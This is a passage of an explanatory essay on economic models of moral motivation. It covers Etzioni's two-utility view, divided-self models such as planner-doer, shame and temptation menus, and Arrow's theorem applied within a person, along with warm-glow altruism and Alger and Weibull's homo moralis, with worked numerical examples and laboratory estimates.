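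Etzioni later relied on an experiment by James Heyman and Dan Ariely, who asked students to drag circles across a computer screen into a box. They paid one group 50 cents, another $5 and a third nothing. The unpaid students moved the most circles, an average of 168, compared with 159 for the $5 group and 101 for the 50-cent group. Etzioni argued that social norms accounted for all 168 circles, not just the nine-circle difference between the unpaid group and the $5 group, because the unpaid students had no pay to work for. He added that norms must have motivated the paid students too, since they received their money before they began and would have lost nothing by doing no work.

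Paying participants in advance does rule out the simplest self-interested account of all three groups. But students may drag circles because they are bored or would be embarrassed to do nothing in front of an experimenter, and neither motive is a moral commitment. The figures are also in some doubt. In 2021 *Psychological Science* published an expression of concern about the paper because some of its statistics were inconsistent and the original data were no longer available to resolve the discrepancies.

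### A balance without a formula

Etzioni held that people try to balance pleasure and morality rather than maximise either. This describes much of ordinary life well. For example, most people with an elderly father in another town neither move in with him nor stop visiting. But the idea of balance doesn't specify how often they will visit.

Suppose a daughter can visit her father up to four times a month, and that the pleasure and affirmation she gets from each number of visits have the following scores.

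| Visits a month | Pleasure | Morality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 23 | 90 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 91 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |

She would maximise pleasure by never visiting and morality by visiting four times. If a balance means the highest sum of the two scores, she visits once. If it means the highest product, which penalises a very low score on either side, she visits twice. If it means equal scores, she visits three times. Etzioni gave no formula for choosing among these, and critics object that any such comparison implies a common scale.

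Margolis's rule does not have this gap. In the worked example, anyone who accepts the assumptions about S, G and W has to accept that Smith gives $20 out of $100, and also what follows when his income doubles. Those assumptions may be wrong, but evidence can show this. By contrast, if the daughter's train fare doubled, Etzioni could say that she had kept her balance if she still visited twice a month, or that she had found a new one if she visited once.

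In *Amitai Etzioni*, a sympathetic review of the book, Scharpf (1990) made a broader version of this criticism. Economists can predict a good deal from prices and quantities because they assume that people want money or goods, see their situation accurately and calculate well. Etzioni wanted a theory that could compete with theirs at prediction, and often said that you can't beat a theory with nothing. But the book does not specify which choices people will tend to make when they act on moral considerations. To predict anything, a researcher must first find out what these particular people believe, which norms their community enforces and what their emotional state is. Scharpf thought this might be the best anyone can do, but added that good social scientists had always worked this way.

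Scharpf cites the one bold prediction in Etzioni's book, that when prices, interest rates or taxes change, people will more often carry on as before than respond as economists expect. This is too strong as a general claim. For example, smokers buy fewer cigarettes when cigarette taxes rise, although many go on smoking.

Etzioni also described moral influences that do not involve weighing one value against another. In his view, moral values and emotions affect people's choice of means as well as their goals, and set the limits within which people calculate at all. A job applicant may spend days working out how to present her experience without ever considering a forged degree as an option. Margolis's formula cannot represent this, because a large enough gain to S can outweigh any given gain to G, so a high enough salary would always lead her to forge the degree. An economist might represent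 the applicant better by removing some options before comparing the rest than by giving her a second utility.

### Whether the list would stop at two

In 1986, Etzioni addressed the worry that recognising a separate utility for moral acts could lead to demands for others, such as love, honour and curiosity. The fear was that the resulting "conceptual anarchy" would force theorists to look for a common denominator and so return to a single utility. Etzioni considered whether a few more utilities might need recognition, and argued that the fear was unfounded.

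The arguments for a separate moral source suggest a test that keeps the list of sources of value short. Something qualifies only if people pursue it even against their pleasure, and if calling it pleasure would make the word meaningless. A taste for opera fails, because a person who goes to the cinema instead has only chosen one pleasure over another. Curiosity probably fails for the same reason. Love is a harder case, since a parent who sits up all night with a sick child is neither enjoying it nor, usually, thinking about duty.

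*The Moral Dimension* avoids a third utility by grouping such cases with morality as "normative-affective" factors. Scharpf considered this a false simplification. The category includes someone keeping a promise on principle, someone following a dress code and someone overcome with rage, who have little in common except that standard economic models describe none of them well. There are still only two utilities, but the second is so varied that a researcher who knows it is at work can predict almost nothing about what the person will do. Margolis had a similar difficulty defining the group, although his G must at least rank outcomes by somebody's welfare.

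### I and We

Etzioni thought that people acquire their moral commitments from their communities but can also resist their communities' influence. He contrasted this "I and We" view with two older positions. One treats society as the source of all value and its members as parts of it. The other treats individuals as complete in themselves and society as an arrangement among them. Etzioni held that individuals and communities need each other, and that the tension between them is unavoidable and partly useful.

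Etzioni complained that many economists treat the consumer as someone born fully formed in their mid-twenties, with preferences that were "immaculately conceived." Children get their first preferences from parents, teachers and the surrounding culture, and adults' preferences go on changing. How much people save, for instance, depends partly on whether they grew up thinking of debt as shameful. (Etzioni later proposed machines that would learn their users' moral preferences.)

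The economist Paul Samuelson had suggested that psychologists and sociologists explain where preferences come from, while economists take them as given. Etzioni answered that preferences and prices change at the same time and affect each other. As concern for the environment spreads, people cycle more and buy more efficient cars. This changes the price of fuel, which then changes how much they drive. If car use falls by a tenth in a year when fuel also becomes more expensive, a researcher who assumes preferences are fixed will attribute the whole fall to the higher price.

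The same view has a political side. *Communitarianism and Morality* (Bowring, 1997) quotes Etzioni's claim that a society works well only if most members "voluntarily heed their moral commitments and social responsibilities" most of the time. Etzioni applied this to markets too, arguing that competition depends on trust, social ties and government rules that it does not produce and can wear away. In *The road not taken*, Beckert (2008) suspects that sociologists of the economy largely ignored the book partly because it mixes claims about how people act with claims about how they ought to organise the economy. Beckert admires its case against selfish maximisation but doubts the I and We view, which may rely too heavily on social norms to explain how modern economies hold together.

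The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described norms as a kind of tax or subsidy, meaning that people obey them to avoid losing something, such as their neighbours' good opinion. Etzioni accepted that people sometimes calculate in this way but thought that norms mostly influence them without their noticing, through upbringing and persuasion. How far people internalise norms is partly an empirical question. If Sunstein's description is right, people should obey much less when nobody can see them.

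Etzioni cites a field experiment by the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer, who sent letters to tens of thousands of Michigan households before a primary election in 2006. Turnout was 29.7 percent among people who received no letter, 31.5 percent among those whose letter reminded them of their civic duty, and 37.8 percent among those whose letter listed which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. Later mailings in other elections have also raised turnout, usually by less.

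The threat of exposure added about eight points and the appeal to duty about two, which favours Sunstein's view. But the letters could show only what persuades people to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Nearly 30 percent voted without a letter, and some of them may have had the strongest sense of duty.

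## The divided self: two parties in conflict inside one person

Etzioni left open how a person settles a conflict between pleasure and morality. Other theorists assigned the conflicting aims to separate parties inside the person and described how these parties restrain, tempt, shame or bargain with each other. The first formal model of this kind was about saving and overeating, and moral versions came later.

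### The planner and the doer

In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler recalls putting out a large bowl of cashews before dinner when he was a graduate student. He and his guests quickly ate half of it, and when he hid the rest in the pantry, everyone thanked him. In standard economic theory, his guests had no reason to be grateful, because anyone who wanted no more nuts could have stopped eating.

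In 1981 Thaler and Hersh Shefrin explained such cases by dividing a person into a doer, who cares only about pleasure now, and a planner, who cares about pleasure over a whole lifetime. The doer decides how much to eat or spend at each moment. The planner can only influence that decision, much as an employer influences a worker. It can do so through commitment, such as putting the nuts out of reach, or through willpower, which Thaler describes as something like guilt. Guilt makes each bite less enjoyable, so the doer stops sooner.

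Suppose a person has $200 to last two weeks, and each week's pleasure is the square root of that week's spending. The planner wants to maximise total pleasure, but the guilt that restrains the doer reduces that total. Left alone, the doer spends everything in the first week, for a total of √200, or about 14.1. Spending $100 a week would give 10 + 10 = 20, but if it takes 3 units of guilt to hold the doer to $100 in the first week, the total falls to 17. If holding the doer to $120 takes only 1.5 units, the total is about 18.4, so the planner does better to allow some overspending. A locked savings account would avoid the guilt, but the person couldn't use the locked money if the car broke down in the first week.

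The model implies that a compulsory pension should raise total saving, because it makes people save without the planner having to use guilt. *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017) cites Danish evidence that people do not fully offset compulsory saving by saving less elsewhere. This is weak evidence for two selves, since people who never look at their accounts would also fail to offset it. Inertia has a strong effect on saving. In one American company, participation in a savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the company enrolled employees automatically and let them opt out.

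### When the conflict is moral

The planner and the doer disagree about timing, but both want pleasure for the same person. In *Multiple Utility Concepts*, Musialik and Musialik (2019) point out that the planner's utility is a function of the utilities of the separate periods, which makes the planner the final authority. S and G are not related in this way. If Smith gives $20 to a flood fund, he may never be better off for it, so adding up his lifetime pleasures will not settle whether he should have given.

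It is also less clear which side needs restraining. Few people later wish they had eaten more cashews, but someone who gave $200 to a collector at the door may regret it, and so may someone who gave nothing.

The selfish side can also plan ahead, unlike the doer, who does not think about the future and so never acts in advance to thwart the planner. A person who expects to be asked for money can arrange not to be asked, as shoppers in some field experiments have done by using another door. In the model that follows, a person avoids a generous option in this way because other people would see them turn it down.

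### Shame and the choice of a menu

In *Ashamed to be selfish*, Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012) study someone who divides money with a passive recipient in two stages. She first chooses a menu of possible divisions without the recipient seeing. She then picks a division from the menu while the recipient watches. She feels shame if the menu included a division that followed the social norm more closely than the one she picked.

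In the simplest version of the model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(a) + β·φ(a)] − max [β·φ(b)]

where a and b each range over all the divisions in A. Here u(a) is how much she likes division a when nobody is watching, φ(a) is how well it meets her own idea of the norm, and β is how strongly she feels shame. If she picks a, she therefore gets u(a) minus β times the gap between the highest φ on the menu and φ(a). The function u is close to S, although it can include some private concern for the recipient. The norm φ need not be the same as G, because it describes what she thinks she ought to do, which may not be whatever does the group most good.

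Suppose Jones has $10 and can keep it all, give $2 to a recipient or split it evenly. Let u be the number of dollars she keeps, and let φ be u multiplied by the number of dollars the recipient gets, so that the three divisions score 0, 16 and 25 on the norm. Let β be 0.15.

| Menu | What Jones picks | Shame | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | Keep all | 0 | 10 |
| Keep all, give $2 | Give $2 | 0 | 8 |
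| Keep all, give $2, split evenly | Give $2 | 1.35 | 6.65 |
| Keep all, split evenly | Keep all | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Split evenly | Split evenly | 0 | 5 |

Jones never picks the even split when she has an alternative, but having it on the menu makes her worse off. In private, she would rather accept $7 for herself and nothing for the recipient than face a public choice between keeping $10 and splitting it. When the even split is available, being able to give $2 helps her because it cheaply reduces her shame.

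In public, she always picks the option that maximises u + βφ, which is 10 for keeping everything, 10.4 for giving $2 and 8.75 for splitting evenly. Anyone who saw only these picks would think she had one utility function and a mild taste for sharing. The conflict shows only in her choice of menu, which is why some theorists use menu choices to recover both functions. In the general version of the model, shame need not be proportional to the gap, so the best option on the menu can also affect which of the others she picks.

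Dillenberger and Sadowski derive the model from axioms about how a person ranks menus. The basic axioms require her to rank all menus consistently, without sudden jumps when the dollar amounts change slightly. The axiom that allows for shame, left betweenness, requires that combining two menus never produces one that is better than both. In standard theory, a combined menu is exactly as good as the better of its parts, since a person can ignore the other options. Left betweenness also allows it to be worse. For example, Jones values a menu offering only the option to keep everything at 10 and one offering only the even split at 5, but values the two combined at 6.25.

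Another axiom concerns the norm, which an observer can infer from the options she avoids. If adding division b to a menu that contains division a makes the menu worse for her, b can only have done harm by raising the standard, so she must consider b more norm-abiding than a. The axiom requires these inferred norms to form a consistent ranking. With further axioms, the most norm-abiding division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains, each measured on a suitable scale, and Jones's φ is a simple case of this.

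Left betweenness excludes the familiar wish to have a selfish option available in order to turn it down. A person who is proud of sharing could have this wish, and so value a choice between "keep all" and "split evenly" more than either option alone.

### Which motive is the temptation

In *Impure altruism and impure selfishness* (2015), the economist Kota Saito modeled pride as well as shame. The model has separate numbers for altruism, pride in acting altruistically, shame at acting selfishly, and the temptation to act selfishly. Saito calls people impurely altruistic if they are selfish in private but share when watched, out of pride or shame, and impurely selfish if they care about others but give in to temptation.

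The second type wants the opposite menu from Jones, who would pay to have the generous option removed. Suppose Lee, on reflection, values the even split at 10 and keeping everything at 6, but feels a temptation of 3 to keep the money and none to split it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 formula for temptation is the same as the one for Jones, with temptation in place of βφ. If both options are available, Lee splits the money because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting temptation takes away 3 units. That menu is therefore worth 7, while a menu with only the even split is worth 10, so Lee would pay to have the selfish option removed.

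According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, later economists showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can be rewritten as a planner-doer model. The 3 units Lee loses are much like the guilt a planner uses on a doer. *Temptation and Guilt*, by Jawwad Noor and Linxia Ren, adds a loss for people who give in, because they feel guilty about falling short of their own standard. In a model with both losses, Lee would lose something whether resisting temptation or yielding to it.

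People can also be tempted to give. A man who has set aside his whole charity budget for malaria nets may, against his better judgement, give $20 to a collector holding a photograph of an injured dog. Next time he may cross the road to avoid the collector, as Jones would, though for a different reason.

One way to tell them apart is to let them decide unseen whether to put money in the tin. Jones should then stop avoiding the collector, since nobody would see her refuse, while the man would keep crossing the road because the photograph would still tempt him. But a person who felt guilty about refusing would also keep crossing, so the test identifies shame but can't distinguish guilt from a temptation to give. Regret might help distinguish those two, since the man regrets giving and the guilty person regrets refusing.

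### A person as a small society

The models of shame and temptation use numbers that can be added and subtracted. If the two parties could only rank the options, combining their rankings would be like combining votes in an election. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause took up this problem in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. They applied Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting to the rankings inside one person.

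Combining a person's motives by majority vote can go wrong. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs A, B and C. She ranks them A, B, C by pay, B, C, A by closeness to her family, and C, A, B by usefulness to others. If she compares the jobs in pairs and follows the majority of her three motives, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vienneau (2010) points out in *Faustian Agents* that the result then depends on the order in which the pairs come up.

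Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. Applied to S and G, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes are roughly as follows:

- The procedure works whatever the rankings by S and G happen to be.
- It produces a single ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If S and G both rank one option above another, so does the person.
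- The person's ranking of any two options depends only on how S and G rank those two.
- Neither S nor G always gets its way.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. In the formulation of *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the only procedures that satisfy the agreement and independence conditions (the third and fourth here) are dictatorships.

The proof is short with two rankings and three options. The resident with a free Saturday now has a third option, mowing a neighbour's lawn. Suppose the overall ranking places the kitchen above the river when S ranks the kitchen higher and G ranks the river higher. By the independence condition, this must hold wherever S and G place the lawn.

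Suppose S ranks the options kitchen, river, lawn, and G ranks them river, lawn, kitchen. Both prefer the river to the lawn, so the river beats the lawn overall. The kitchen beats the river, so it must also beat the lawn, although only S prefers it to the lawn. By independence, S must therefore win whenever it prefers the kitchen to the lawn and G prefers the lawn. Next suppose S ranks them lawn, kitchen, river, and G ranks them as before. Both prefer the lawn to the kitchen, and the kitchen beats the river, so the lawn beats the river, although only S prefers it. Repeating these two steps shows that S wins the conflict over every other pair. If the river had won the first conflict, the same argument would show that G wins them all.

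Allowing a tie leads to a contradiction. Suppose the kitchen and the river tie whenever S prefers the kitchen and G prefers the river. If S ranks the options kitchen, lawn, river and G ranks them river, kitchen, lawn, the kitchen beats the lawn because both prefer it. The river ties with the kitchen, so it also beats the lawn. If S instead ranks them lawn, kitchen, river and G ranks them river, lawn, kitchen, the lawn beats the kitchen because both prefer it, so it also beats the river. In both cases S prefers the lawn to the river and G prefers the river to the lawn, so independence requires the same result, but the river wins in the first case and the lawn in the second.

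### How Margolis avoids the theorem

Margolis escapes Arrow's result because the fair-share rule uses the amounts of S and G, not just their rankings. In the Saturday example, with the original scores and a weight of 1 on G, the river beats the kitchen by 7 to 5. If G for the river falls from 6 to 3, the kitchen wins by 5 to 4, although the rankings by S and by G stay the same. Margolis therefore gives up the independence condition as Arrow stated it, in terms of rankings alone. The rule can still compare two options without information about a third, as long as it can use the amounts of S and G.

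Arrow excluded amounts of utility because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that even limited comparisons, such as whether one person gains more from a change than another, allow more ways of combining preferences. Such comparisons seem easier within one person. Smith cannot feel a stranger's disappointment, but he can consider both his own loss and the town's gain before he decides.

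Smith may still not know the amounts. Gaertner's (2018) *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* describes a similar dispute about how scientists weigh accuracy, simplicity and other virtues when choosing between theories. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested avoiding Arrow's result by using numbers, as scientists do when they multiply probabilities. Jacob Stegenga replied that for most of these virtues scientists have only rankings, which they cannot compare with each other. A critic could make the same objection to G, since Smith may be sure that a flood wall is better for the town than a bandstand without knowing how much better.

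The theorem is a more serious problem for Etzioni if "irreducible" means that pleasure and morality share no scale. A person with only the two rankings must then either always favor one source of value when the two conflict or give up another of Arrow's conditions. Musialik and Musialik read Etzioni's examples as treating morality only as a constraint on the pursuit of pleasure. On that reading, morality takes priority whenever it forbids something, as with the job applicant who never considers forging a degree. This leaves much less room for the balance Etzioni described.

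Allowing gaps in the inner rankings does not help much. In *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder (2014) lets each part of a person's identity leave some options unranked. Under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one part still dictates the person's ranking, and where that part leaves options unranked, so does the person, whatever the other parts favour. Binder finds that the problem eases when the parts' values overlap enough. S and G may often overlap in this way, but a trading rule is needed for when they conflict.

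Some theorists accept that people fail Arrow's conditions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats a person's decision as a "social" choice among the influences on them. It uses Arrow's theorem to help explain inconsistencies such as framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently.

### Games between the parties

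In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1991) compared individual decisions with those of groups. As Musialik and Musialik explain it, Kavka suggested that a person's choice is sometimes the outcome of a game between subagents, each pursuing one value. The outcome depends on the rules of the game and on what each subagent wants. S and G then don't need a common scale, because each party compares only its own gains and losses.

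One of Kavka's examples is an inner prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose S-Smith and G-Smith share $100. Each can claim money now or wait until the end of the month, when sales and a matching scheme for donations will make each dollar worth $1.50. If both wait, each gets $75 worth, measured by his own standard. If only one claims now, he takes all $100 and the other gets nothing. If both claim now, each gets $50 worth. Claiming now is better for each, whatever the other does, so both claim.

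Smith ends up with less S and less G than he could have had. No positive weights on S and G could produce this choice, because waiting is better on both. Kavka's approach can therefore explain some of the choices that Margolis later attributed to misreading the situation, but it gives up Arrow's condition that a person follow S and G when they agree. A theorist must still specify the rules of the game, and the dilemma depends on them. It would disappear, for example, if S-Smith could lock away half the money at the start of the month. The rules therefore need the same independent support as a trading rule, and they are harder to observe.

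The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes inner bargaining as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present motives and the ones they expect to have later. A person who treats today's choice as a test case for similar future choices has more reason to resist a small immediate reward. Ainslie calls the resulting resolutions personal rules. The idea extends to moral choices. A resident who thinks "if I skip the clean-up today, I'll skip it every time" has more reason to go this Saturday, because they believe their future attendance is also at stake.

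### Are the selves real?

The philosopher Jon Elster edited *The Multiple Self*, the 1986 volume that contains Steedman and Krause's chapter, but doubted that readers should take the selves literally. He argued that, except in pathological cases, there is just one person, who may have conflicting motives and has to sort them out, rather than a group of little people struggling inside the head.

One reason to agree is that literal selves would need almost as much explaining as the person. A G-Smith who can foresee a matching scheme, make a threat and keep a bargain has most of Smith's abilities, and could presumably have inner conflicts too. Brain research does not settle whether the selves are literal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Shefrin and Thaler compared the planner to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in long-term planning, and the doer to the limbic system,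 which produces short-term emotions and desires. But two brain systems can contribute to a decision without either having aims of its own.

In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs takes the middle position that a person can have several conflicting personas but only one underlying mind.

Elster's doubt matters more for some of these models than for others. Jones's shame can be explained with only one person who has a private ranking, a norm and a dislike of falling short in public. The planner, too, can be a figure of speech for someone who thinks ahead and finds restraint unpleasant. Kavka's games depend more on there being two parties, because the prisoner's dilemma arises only if S-Smith and G-Smith act separately and cannot trust each other. A single Smith who knew about the sales and the matching scheme could simply wait.

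## The single-utility view: moral motives inside one function

On the single-utility view, Smith's moral motives, whether concern for others or for doing right, belong to the same utility function as his concern for food and rent. He has no second utility function or separate selves, and he picks the option that scores highest overall.

### The argument from parsimony

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. They complained of the "endless degrees of freedom" that tastes provide, since a change in taste can explain any change in behaviour. An economist could attribute a rise in charitable giving to a new taste for giving, and a fall to the loss of that taste. Prices and incomes allow much less freedom, because economists can measure them and the theory predicts which way people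 will respond.

Stigler and Becker used music to show how people's behavior can change while their tastes stay the same. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker suggested that practice makes them better at listening, so they get more appreciation from each hour. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes less time, they seek more of it.

They treated gifts to approved charities as one way of gaining social distinction, along with fashionable clothes and prestigious jobs. Distinction is relative, so when the neighbours spend more on it, a person has to spend more to keep up. Margolis's model predicts the opposite, that a person gives the same or less when others give more. The desire for distinction also doesn't explain gifts that nobody will hear about.

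Stigler and Becker argued against assuming that tastes shift or differ between people, not against moral motives as such. But their standard is equally hard to meet whether one adds a second utility or puts a moral term in a single function. The addition has to predict what people do in situations other than the one that suggested it.

### Impure altruism

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, added one term to the standard model of giving. The donor's utility is

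U(s, T, g)

where s is what he spends on himself, T is the total that the charity receives from everyone, and g is his own gift. (Andreoni wrote x for s and G for T.) His gift matters to him twice, once because it raises T and once for its own sake, and the second of these is the warm glow. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* describes two special cases, a pure altruist who cares only about s and T, and an egoist who cares only about s and g.

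A pure altruist cuts his gift by $9.80 when a stranger gives $10. Andreoni also argued that if all donors were like this, the fraction of people who contribute would shrink to zero as the economy grew, which is hard to reconcile with the large number of people who donate to the American Red Cross.

To see what the warm glow changes, suppose Smith's utility is

ln s + 0.005 × T + 0.15 × ln g

He stops giving when another dollar is worth the same to him either way:

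1/s = 0.005 + 0.15/g

With an income of $100 he gives $20, since 1/80 and 0.005 + 0.15/20 both equal 0.0125. A stranger's $10 does not affect this condition, so he still gives $20. If the government taxes him $10 and passes it to the charity, he cuts his gift by about $2.80, whereas a pure altruist who was giving $20 would cut it by the full $10. (Experimenters have since measured this crowding out.)

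With these weights, Smith gives the same amount out of $100 as in the worked example of the fair-share rule. His other gifts are as follows.

| | Fair-share rule | Impure altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Income $100 | $20 | $20 |
| Income $200 | $61 | $64 |
| Income $400 | $168 | $224 |
| Income $100, gifts do twice as much good | $30 | $32 |

Andreoni's model is therefore very close to Margolis's. Valuing T is goods altruism, and valuing g has most of the same effects as participation altruism. In Margolis's model, Smith gives more weight to his own interests as his gifts increase, while in Andreoni's each further dollar of giving adds less glow than the last. Telling the two models apart at ordinary incomes would take a great deal of data.

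The two diverge at high incomes. The impure altruist always values a dollar to the charity at 0.005 or more, and once he has $200 for himself, another dollar of his own spending is worth less than that. He therefore never keeps more than $200, while the fair-share giver keeps $232 out of $400 and more as he gets richer. Even here, an economist could keep the two closer together by choosing a different curve for T.

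The warm-glow term doesn't distinguish well between motives. Andreoni mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other reasons to give, and any of them could make a person value g. Evren and Minardi (2011) offer a way to isolate warm glow using menus. Someone who gets a warm glow, like a person who is proud of sharing, should want the selfish option to be available even if they mean to turn it down. Jones, by contrast, would pay to have the generous option removed.

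### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a model agent, homo moralis, that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They liken this to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If I do x and the other person does y, my utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff I get, π(x, x) is the payoff I would get if the other person also did x, and k is my degree of morality, between 0 and 1. I am purely selfish when k is 0. When k is 1, I do whatever would be best for me if we both did it, regardless of what the other person will do.

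Suppose that Brown and a stranger can each pay $2 to give the other $6. If both pay, each gains $4. If neither pays, neither gains anything. If only one pays, that person loses $2 and the other gains $6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each is $2 better off not paying, whatever the other does.

If Brown expects the stranger to pay, paying has a utility of 4, because she gets $4 in fact and would get $4 if the stranger did as she does. Not paying gets her $6 in fact and nothing if both refused, so its utility is 6 × (1 − k). She pays if

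4 ≥ 6 × (1 − k), which means k ≥ 1/3.

If she expects the stranger to refuse, paying has a utility of −2 × (1 − k) + 4k, or 6k − 2, and refusing has a utility of 0. She again pays if k is at least 1/3. In games of this form the threshold is always the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the other person.

Other prisoner's dilemmas have two thresholds. Let r be the payoff when both cooperate, p the payoff when both defect, t the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and c the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If Brown must either cooperate or defect outright, she cooperates with an expected cooperator when k ≥ (t − r)/(t − p), and with an expected defector when k ≥ (p − c)/(r − c). With payoffs of t = 5, r = 3, p = 1 and c = 0, the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. At k = 0.4 she would, strangely for a moral person, cooperate with an expected defector and defect against an expected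 cooperator.

An ordinary altruist who valued a stranger's dollar at a third of her own would also be just willing to pay $2 to give $6. The two motives can lead to different choices in coordination games. Suppose two firms each choose between two technical standards. They get 2 each if both choose the better one, 1 each if both choose the worse one, and nothing if they differ. An altruist who expects the other firm to choose the worse standard will choose it too, because switching would hurt both. Homo moralis switches to the better one if k is above 1/2, since 2k is then more than 1. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, find that morality, unlike altruism, can eliminate bad outcomes of this kind.

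For Etzioni, a mark of moral motives was the feeling that anyone in the same position should act the same way. Homo moralis builds a version of this idea into a single utility function. Psychologists have some evidence that people reason this way. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes such reasoning as one of several ways people decide whether an action is wrong.

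### Like meets like

Alger and Weibull derived their formula by asking which preferences natural selection would favour, rather than choosing it because it sounded moral. In their model, people meet in pairs and act on their own preferences without knowing each other's, and those who get higher material payoffs leave more descendants.

The answer depends on how strongly people tend to meet others of their own type. Let a be the probability that a person of type X meets another X, minus the probability that a person of type Y meets an X. Then a is 0 when meetings are random and 1 when people meet only their own type.

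Suppose nearly everyone plays y, and a rare mutant plays x. The mutant meets another mutant with probability a and a member of the majority with probability 1 − a, so it earns on average

(1 − a) × π(x, y) + a × π(x, x)

This is the utility of homo moralis with k equal to a. A majority with that degree of morality already plays the strategy that maximizes this sum, so a mutant can at best do equally well. Alger and Weibull prove that this degree of morality is stable, provided homo moralis always has a single best reply. Whenever a is above 0 and payoffs depend on what both people do, purely selfish people can lose out.

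The same quantity determined whether givers gained or lost in the two villages. With 80 givers in one village and 20 in the other, a giver's neighbours are givers 68 percent of the time on average, and a keeper's 32 percent, a difference of 0.36. Each gift left the giver with one fewer descendant and gave neighbours five more, so givers gained overall because 0.36 is more than a fifth. With 50 givers in each village, the difference is 0, and givers lost.

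So the result depends on the assumption that similar people tend to meet each other. Alger and Weibull point out that people mix with relatives, neighbours and others who share their religion or values, which seems a fair description of most of human history. But the model takes the pattern of meetings as given and does not predict the size of a. Without an estimate of how our ancestors met, it can't explain why k would be 0.1 rather than 0.5.

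### Estimates from the laboratory

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tried to measure k directly. They had 136 people in Tilburg play 18 two-person games for money. These were six prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move, six trust games, and six ultimatum games, in which one player can propose an unequal split and the other can refuse it at a cost to both. Every subject said what they would do in each role and what they expected others to do.

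The utility function they fitted was, in its main version,

u = (1 − k) × (own payoff) − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead) + k × (own payoff if both used my strategy)

A positive α means that the person dislikes having less than the other player, and a positive β that they dislike having more.

The trust games show how to separate k from the rest. Both players get 30 points if the first stays out. If she invests, the second player can either share, which gives each of them 50, or keep, which leaves her 10 and him 90. In another version, sharing gives each 70. If she expects him to keep and cares only about outcomes, the payoff from sharing should not affect her, because it doesn't change the outcome she expects.

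The value of sharing can affect a player's decision to invest if she is partly Kantian. Suppose she would always share if she moved second, does not mind being behind, and has a k of 0.25, which puts a weight of 0.75 on her expected payoff and 0.25 on what she would get if both players followed her plan. She has an even chance of moving first, so planning to invest lowers her expected payoff by 10 points, which count for 7.5. If both players followed that plan, her payoff would rise from 30 to 50. This gain of 20 counts for only 5, so she stays out. If sharing is worth 70 instead, the gain of 40 counts for 10, so she invests.

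Van Leeuwen and Alger set aside 24 subjects whose estimates were extreme and sorted the other 112 into two types, and then into three.

| | Share of subjects | α (behind) | β (ahead) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Every type has a positive k, so none is purely selfish, but their morality is modest, with k usually about 0.1. With no other motive, Brown would pay her $2 only if the stranger received at least $20.

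The Kantian term improved prediction only slightly. When Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted each person's function to 17 games and used it to predict the eighteenth, a function with only self-interest predicted 48.8 percent of choices correctly. Adding α and β raised this to 55.2 percent, and adding the Kantian term k raised it to 55.5 percent. A function with α, β and terms for reciprocity, which let people respond to how the other player had treated them, predicted 59.1 percent correctly.

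The estimates also depend on assumptions about risk. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, so that people are wary of gambles, k is about 0.2 for all types, and the Kantian term substantially improves prediction in the simpler models. But under this assumption, two in five subjects seem to enjoy being ahead, with a β of −0.29. It is reasonable to conclude that something like a Kantian motive was at work in these games, but it is too early to say how strong it was.

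### Personal norms

Payoffs, real or imagined, cannot explain everything people do in such games. Capraro and Perc (2021) collect some counterexamples in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*. People are more likely to accept a split of 8 to 2 against them if the proposer's only alternative was 10 to 0 than if it was 5 to 5. Some people tell the truth when a lie would earn both players more money, even though telling the truth is worse on S and on any G that depends only on payoffs.

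Capraro and Perc propose the utility function

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μ × P(a)

where v(π(a)) is the value to the person of the money that action a brings, P(a) is how right the person thinks the action is, and μ is how much they care about doing what they think right.

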